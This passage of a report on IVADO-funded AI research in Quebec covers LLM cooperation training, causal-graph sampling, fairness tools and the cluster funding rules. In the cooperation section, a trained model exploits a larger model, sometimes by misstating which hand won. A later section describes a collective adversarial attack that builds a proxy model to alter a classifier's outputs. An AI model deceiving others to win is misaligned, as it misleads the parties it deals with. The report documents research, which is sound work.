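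The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small Chinese model, eight times with each method. The "greedy" players below learned only from their own reward, while the "unconditional cooperators" learned from the sum of both players' rewards.

| Pairing | Average points per round |
|---|---|
| Greedy with greedy | 27.5 each |
| Unconditional cooperator with the same | 49.9 each |
| Unconditional cooperator with greedy | 17.5 and 50.6 |
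| Advantage Alignment with the same | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with unconditional cooperator | 44.9 and 37.1 |

Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from full cooperation in return for protection against greedy players. It also somewhat exploited players who never retaliated. In another experiment, a greedy learner learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model running at low reasoning effort, sometimes by misstating which hand had won. New learners playing against a fixed Advantage Alignment player got their best results by cooperating.

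The method is still unreliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3, ended in malformed text. Training also requires access to the other player's rewards, although the trained agent does not need them. All the games had two players and no outsiders who could be hurt. In a real market, two sellers' agents that learned to cooperate might hurt buyers by keeping prices high.

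### Sampling many explanations

Data seldom show which causal explanation is right. If two genes are usually active together, the first may activate the second, the second may activate the first, or a third may drive both. A system that reports only its best guess hides this uncertainty. In its 2024 slides, the cluster proposed considering many explanations, each weighted by its probability.

Bayes' rule gives the weights. For a causal graph G, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and data D,

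P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) P(G)

The right-hand side multiplies how well the graph predicts the data by how plausible the graph was beforehand. Computing this for one graph can be easy, but the number of graphs makes the problem difficult. If no chain of arrows may loop back on itself, there are 25 possible graphs for three variables and more than four quintillion for ten.

Tristan Deleu's doctoral thesis, *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), which Bengio supervised and Sridhar examined, addresses this with GFlowNets, a method that Bengio and others introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet starts with an empty graph and adds one arrow at a time. At each step, a neural network assigns probabilities to the possible next arrows and to stopping. The aim is to stop at each graph with a probability proportional to its reward R(G), which here is the right-hand side of Bayes' rule. If only three graphs were possible,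 with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, the GFlowNet should produce them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time.

A common way to train one is to enforce a balance along every path from the empty graph to a finished one:

Z × P_F(path) = R(G) × P_B(path | G)

P_F is the probability that the network follows this path. Z is the total of all the rewards, which the program estimates as it learns. P_B divides a graph's reward among the orders in which its arrows could have been added. In the example, Z is 10. If the graph with reward 6 has two arrows, the network can build it in two orders, each with half of the reward. Each path should then have a probability of 0.3, since 10 × 0.3 = 6 × 0.5. The program tries paths, compares the two sides of the equation and adjusts the network to reduce the difference, so it never has to list every graph.

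Older methods move from graph to graph and must start again for each new set of samples. A trained GFlowNet can be reused, which often makes it much faster, according to the survey *From topology learning to graph generation* (2026). But the balance guarantees correct probabilities only if the neural network can represent them. In *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference*, da Silva, Whitammer and Lahlou (2026) constructed a case in which a common type of network could not distinguish between two possible next arrows, so it chose them equally often, even when the target was 90 percent for one resulting graph and 10 percent for the other. Giving the sampler a memory of the order in which it had added earlier arrows fixed the problem.

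Sridhar has pursued the same goal by reducing the number of graphs to consider. One method described on her Mila page uses background information to sort variables into types and assumes that variables of the same type play similar causal roles. All of this work concerns causes among measured variables. The cluster's more ambitious plan was to sample symbolic explanations with hidden variables, and its slides left open whether GFlowNets could do that at scale.

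### Who should get the credit

Cluster members wrote or supervised the work on web agents, explanations, cooperation and causal graphs, and the subjects match the cluster's program, but that does not establish that IVADO paid for the work. Neither Bhan and colleagues nor Piche and colleagues mention IVADO or any other funder in the main text of their papers, but Hussin's paper on genetic ancestry gives an IVADO grant number.

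IVADO most plausibly had some influence on the work on cooperation. The 2024 slides included a proposal to study how language models exploit each other in negotiations and to use the same family of methods to make them cooperate, which is essentially what Piche and colleagues did a year later. But Courville's group had already published a related method in May 2024, so the slides may have described research already under way. GFlowNets predate the cluster by three years, and researchers were using them to find causal graphs by 2022.

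Several institutions can also claim the same paper. *NeuroFaith* has five authors, of whom four work in Paris, and Chandar signed it as a member of Mila and Université de Montréal. Mila's list of papers accepted at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference, includes work by Bengio, Chandar, Courville and Gidel. Sridhar holds a chair funded through CIFAR, and the research lab of ServiceNow, a software company, has a page about her that lists papers she wrote with the lab's scientists. Attribution is unclear even within IVADO, since Bengio and Courville each belong to four clusters.

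Grants overlap in the same way. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) reported ten awards from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program. One went to a project led by Bengio on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, which is close to the cluster's work on explanation. That award was worth $100,000, according to iNFOnews.ca's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. Gidel has a project on synthetic data under a joint program with France, according to IVADO's *Canada-France partnership to support research on artificial intelligence* (2025). Bengio is also scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit where he is trying to build AI that is honest by design, as he told 80,000 Hours. If that effort draws on GFlowNets or the cluster's research into explanations, IVADO, Mila,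 CIFAR and LawZero could all reasonably say they had contributed.

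## Fairness projects, individual awards and the next round of cluster funding, 2024 to 2026

Besides the safety cluster, two R3AI clusters study problems close to AI safety. One works on responsible governance, and the other on ethics, diversity and Indigenous engagement. Both include lawyers, ethicists and social scientists as well as computer scientists, and most of their projects are about how people and organizations use AI. IVADO has also made about 40 smaller awards since 2024, few of them on safety. It is now deciding which clusters to fund until 2030.

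### Responsible governance

Foutse Khomh of Polytechnique, Lyse Langlois of Université Laval and Pierre-Majorique Léger of HEC Montréal lead the governance cluster. IVADO's *Implementation science and responsible governance* lists 14 projects. Five concern the rules for AI, eight concern how organizations use it, and one covers both. Léger and Sylvain Sénécal, who ran the earlier program on human-centered AI, are now studying how professionals who work with AI can stay aware of what is happening around them. Vera Bekes of McGill and Nizar Bouguila of Concordia University are testing whether greater transparency stops vulnerable people from trusting AI too much. AJung Moon of McGill and Pierre Larouche of Université de Montréal are looking for gaps in Canada's rules for embodied AI, such as robots.

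The cluster's official goals include defining "trustworthy and safe AI" and proposing rules that would help democracies withstand the risks of increasingly powerful systems. The project closest to technical safety research is Bei Jiang's, at the University of Alberta, on measuring the risk of rare events in language models. Ordinary testing is bad at finding rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer with probability *p*, and the test questions are a random sample of real ones, then

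P(no dangerous answer in n tests) = (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is one in a million. A tester who asks 10,000 questions has a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a service that answers 100 million questions a day would give about 100 dangerous answers in that time. To be 95 percent confident that *p* is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million questions in a row without a failure. A better statistical method would have to reach the same confidence with far fewer questions.

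In September 2025 the cluster invited proposals for new projects. IVADO (2025) offered a total of $100,000 for up to four projects, or $25,000 each if all four were funded.

### Ethics, diversity and Indigenous engagement

Joé T. Martineau of HEC Montréal, Annie Pullen Sansfaçon of Université de Montréal and Daniel Weinstock of McGill lead the ethics cluster. Their program's three themes are the future of responsible AI, the power of different groups over the technology, and the ethical foundations of AI and its use in practice. The cluster has a separate function for work with First Peoples and marginalized groups. One project there uses AI to reconnect the myths and legends of the Huron-Wendat, a First Nation, with the places they describe.

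The cluster awards its own non-renewable, one-year grants of up to $40,000. It announced a first call in March 2025, according to IVADO (2025), and a second that September, for projects starting in January 2026. Under the rules in IVADO's *Call for Participation* (2025), the lead applicant had to be a professor at a Quebec university who did not yet belong to any cluster. The grants could fund only new projects, and recipients had to take part in the cluster's activities.

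IVADO lists 12 current projects but does not say which came from these calls. Four of the project leaders are not on IVADO's earlier membership lists for any of the ten clusters, so they are the most likely winners. One of them, Jean-Sébastien Dessureault of Université du Québec à Trois-Rivières, is developing scenarios and explainable measures for testing whether AI systems are aligned. His project is the only one in the ethics cluster with "alignment" in its title.

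### A fairness tool for the people affected

Pullen Sansfaçon and Ulrich Aïvodji, a computer scientist at the engineering school ÉTS Montréal, lead the cluster's project on protective optimization technologies. Both already belonged to the cluster, so the project probably did not receive one of the $40,000 grants.

Most fairness techniques are meant for whoever runs the system. FairCal, for instance, reduces racial disparities in face verification only if the operator installs it. In *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions* (2018), Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues objected that a company may have neither the incentive nor the means to fix the harm it causes, and proposed tools that the people affected could use themselves. The harm need not involve discrimination. *POTs* (2018) includes a case study of traffic routing, where an app can save its users time by sending them down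 other people's quiet streets.

A recent version of the idea lets people correct a model's mistakes about their group without the operator's help. *Test-Time Collective Action* works as follows:

1. Members of the group send queries to the system and pool the answers.
2. They use the pooled answers to build a proxy, a model that imitates the original.
3. They search the proxy for a change to the input that turns the wrong answer into the right one.
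4. Anyone in the group can then make that change to their own input, including people who contributed nothing.

*Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) compared this with people working alone, each limited to 100 queries. With only 500 pooled answers, the group raised the model's accuracy on its members to 57.1 percent, higher than the individuals' average. The group had a larger advantage in the number of queries needed. It took roughly 23,000 queries to reach its best result, which it could then share freely, while 1,000 people working separately would need about 2.3 million queries, or 2,300 each, to reach theirs. If the members split the cost of the queries equally, each would pay less than a person working alone once the group had 11 members.

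A person working alone with enough queries can still end up with higher accuracy than the group. At 57.1 percent accuracy, the model was still wrong about more than four in ten members. The correction lasts only until the operator changes the model.

Technically, this is an adversarial attack of the kind that Oberman and Finlay tried to prevent. In the earlier example, a bank rejects reliable borrowers from one neighborhood. If those borrowers learn which details to change in their applications, they can get the loans they deserve, but borrowers who will default can make the same changes. A bank that made its program resistant to such changes would block both groups. Robustness and fairness can therefore conflict when the people harmed have no other remedy.

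IVADO lists no publications for the project, so *Test-Time Collective Action* illustrates the approach but may be unrelated to the grant. The ÉTS list of Aïvodji's publications includes a 2026 paper, written with cluster student Meghana Bhange and two other researchers, that examines collective action against models trained with differential privacy. This technique limits how much any one person's data can affect a model, which protects privacy but also makes it harder for people to influence the model on purpose.

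### Other awards since 2024

The last column of the table counts awards whose published descriptions concern the safety, fairness or interpretability of AI systems.

| Award | Number | Amount | Relevant awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral funding, May 2024 | 9, plus 2 shared with Obvia | $75,000 a year for two years; $25,000 once for each shared award | Topics not in the announcement |
| Exploratory projects, November 2024 | 3 | $300,000 in total | 1 |
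| Exploratory projects, April 2025 | 7 | $654,300 in total | 2 |
| Research chairs, September 2025 | 6 | Not announced | 0, but 2 on ethics |
| Canada-France projects, November 2025 | 10, of which IVADO supplements 5 | $3,292,500, plus $300,000 from IVADO | 1 of the 5 |
| Exploratory projects, June 2026 | 7 | $749,337 in total | 0 |
| RISE seed grants, launched October 2026 | Up to 3 | Up to $125,000 each for one year | Undecided; one place is for AI ethics |
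| Postdoctoral funding, 2027 competition | About 10 | $80,000 a year for two years | Undecided |

The 2024 postdoctoral researchers worked in fields including agriculture, political science and deep learning, according to IVADO (2024). At least one, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre of McGill, joined the governance cluster. Obvia, an observatory on the social effects of AI, shared the cost of two awards. Applications for the current round closed on November 22, 2026, and IVADO expects to announce the results in early March. Supervisors no longer have to promise candidates extra money, which should help professors with small budgets, but each may now support only one applicant.

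The two chairs on ethics went to Martineau, for organizational ethics and AI governance, and to Warut Khern-am-nuai of McGill, for the economics and ethics of AI. HEC Montréal describes both as work on how organizations should adopt AI.

Most of the money for the Canada-France projects came from sources other than IVADO. NSERC, the federal agency for research in natural sciences and engineering, announced the funding with the two other federal research agencies and IVADO. IVADO is giving five of the Canadian recipients an extra $20,000 a year for three years. Of the five, only Jackie Cheung of McGill has a project relevant to this report, on evaluating generative AI reliably in real-world settings.

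IVADO offers the RISE grants jointly with Connected Minds, a program at York University and Queen's University in Ontario that also receives money from the Canada First Research Excellence Fund. Each team must include researchers from both networks. IVADO plans one grant for research connecting AI with neuroscience and one for AI ethics, which includes fairness, transparency and reducing bias (IVADO, 2026). A third is for a project in either field that deals substantially with Indigenous realities or has an Indigenous leader. Decisions are due on March 15, 2027.

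### Three exploratory projects

Reihaneh Rabbany of McGill, a member of both the safety and ethics clusters, received $100,000 in 2025 to build a simulated online community for studying manipulation by AI. Her co-investigator is Jean-François Godbout, a professor at Université de Montréal. According to IVADO (2025), language models play the users, and the researchers test defenses against different tactics. They could, for example, add a few hundred accounts that spread a false rumor, then run the simulation again with warning labels and compare how many users believe it. Spreading such a rumor among the public for an experiment would be unethical. But the simulation's results will apply to real communities only if the simulated users respond to manipulation much as people do, and language models may be more or less susceptible to it.

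Guillaume Dumas of Université de Montréal received the same amount to study whether language models have stable personalities. His team is designing tests of whether a model's social and emotional responses stay consistent over long conversations, and ways to train models to be more consistent. An average score can hide inconsistency. For example, if a questionnaire asks chatbots to rate their own calmness from 1 to 5, one that always answers 3 has the same average as one that answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half, but only the first would be predictable enough to talk to someone in distress. Dumas also holds one of the six chairs, on AI and psychiatry.

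In the first round, IVADO (2024) gave $100,000 to Serge Prudhomme of Polytechnique and Simone Brugiapaglia of Concordia for work on the accuracy of neural networks in science and engineering. Engineers can use a network to approximate the solution of an equation, such as one that describes the stress on an aircraft wing. Prudhomme and Brugiapaglia want to prove error bounds of the form

‖u − û‖ ≤ ε

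where *u* is the exact solution, *û* is the network's approximation and *ε* is the largest possible error. The bound is useful only if an engineer can calculate *ε* without already knowing *u*. Like Oberman's project of 2020, this one seeks a mathematical guarantee, but for a problem with an exact answer. A chatbot's replies have no such answer to measure the error against.

The table leaves out a 2025 project by Guillaume Lajoie of Université de Montréal, although its title includes "LLM-Alignment". Lajoie is using data on psychedelic drugs to model human consciousness, and hopes eventually to make language models think more like people. This is a third meaning of alignment, in addition to those in the R3AI grant abstract and the safety cluster's program. A model that thinks like a person could still fail to do what its designers intend.

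The seven projects of June 2026 cover legal mediation, economic and political forecasting, critical thinking in schools, satellite networks, giant trees in Panama, film archives and weed control (IVADO, 2026). None of them is about alignment. The school project teaches students to question generative AI but does not study how to make it safer. Christopher Pal, who co-leads the safety cluster, received $100,000 for the film archives project.

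### Catalyst grants from CIFAR

In June 2025, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program at CIFAR announced ten one-year "catalyst" grants for AI safety, worth $100,000 each and $1 million in total. Each grant was worth as much as a typical IVADO exploratory project. IVADO's three rounds of exploratory projects, from November 2024 to June 2026, came to about $1.7 million, of which $300,000 went to the three relevant projects.

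Five of the ten catalyst grants went to teams that include a member of an IVADO cluster. One is the grant to Bengio. Brooks describes another, to Gauthier Gidel, for finding weaknesses in language models automatically with methods adapted from attacks on image classifiers. Khomh and two colleagues in Alberta are developing safety tests for models used in robots, software coding and self-driving cars. Cheung and Jin Guo, also of McGill, are studying how programmers can keep control of AI that writes code. The fifth team, which includes Jian Tang of HEC Montréal, is developing defenses against false information planted in the databases that search tools and chatbots use.

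### The competition for 2027 to 2030

For the second phase of cluster funding, from March 1, 2027 to February 28, 2030, IVADO plans to spend up to $20 million on about 8 to 12 clusters. The indicative maximum for each cluster is $1.95 million, or $650,000 a year, equal to six and a half catalyst grants. If IVADO chose 12 clusters, the average would be at most $1.67 million, or about $556,000 a year. IVADO suggests spending 78 percent of the budget on salaries and professional services. For a cluster receiving the maximum, that would cover about six postdoctoral researchers at IVADO's usual rate, with nothing left for students.

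Existing clusters, including the one on safety, must compete again. IVADO (2026) "strongly supports" continuing successful collaborations, but old and new teams go through the same application process. AI safety as a theme is better protected than the current team, because IVADO's commitment to the Canada First Research Excellence Fund requires the winning clusters to together cover all ten existing themes, including safety. (IVADO's launch announcement calls the theme "Security", probably because the French word *sécurité* means both safety and security.) In the guidelines, IVADO also particularly encourages proposals that fit Canada's new national AI strategy, whose priorities include "safe, trustworthy, and responsible AI".

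This does not guarantee a separate safety cluster. IVADO may add up to three clusters on new themes. If it added three and funded 12 in all, nine would remain for the ten existing themes, so at least two themes would have to share a cluster. Safety could share one with machine learning or governance, for example, and compete with it for the team's money.

Reviewers score a full proposal as follows:

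| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Scientific quality, including originality, methods and attention to equity | 50% |
| Expected results and impact, including effects on underrepresented groups | 30% |
| Work plan, team and budget | 20% |

The joint committee of outside experts and IVADO's scientific leaders judges each proposal's collaborations as well as its fit with R3AI. Its opinion does not count toward the score, but IVADO's leadership considers it when making the final decision. Some of the scientific leaders have an interest in the outcome. Aaron Courville, the scientific director, belongs to the safety cluster and co-leads the machine learning cluster, while Pal is an interim co-director and a leader of the safety cluster. IVADO requires a conflict-of-interest form from everyone eligible for funding.

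The new rules would also change how a cluster works. The safety cluster now has three co-leaders, but each new cluster must have a single principal investigator, with up to three deputies. IVADO suggests four to eight researchers per cluster, while the safety cluster lists 15 professors. Larger teams are allowed, according to IVADO's *Our answers to your most frequently asked questions*, but clusters may no longer run internal calls for projects. That rules out new grants like the ethics cluster's $40,000 awards. Teams must define all their projects at the start, which is especially hard in AI safety because the models they propose to study in 2026 will be long out of date by 2030. They can report changes to the work plan each year. They receive the next year's money only if they have spent at least 70 percent of the previous year's budget and IVADO has approved their report.

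Letters of intent were due on July 31, 2026, and full proposals on November 19. IVADO expects most of the teams it invited to the second stage to succeed, and has scheduled the decisions for February 5, 2027.
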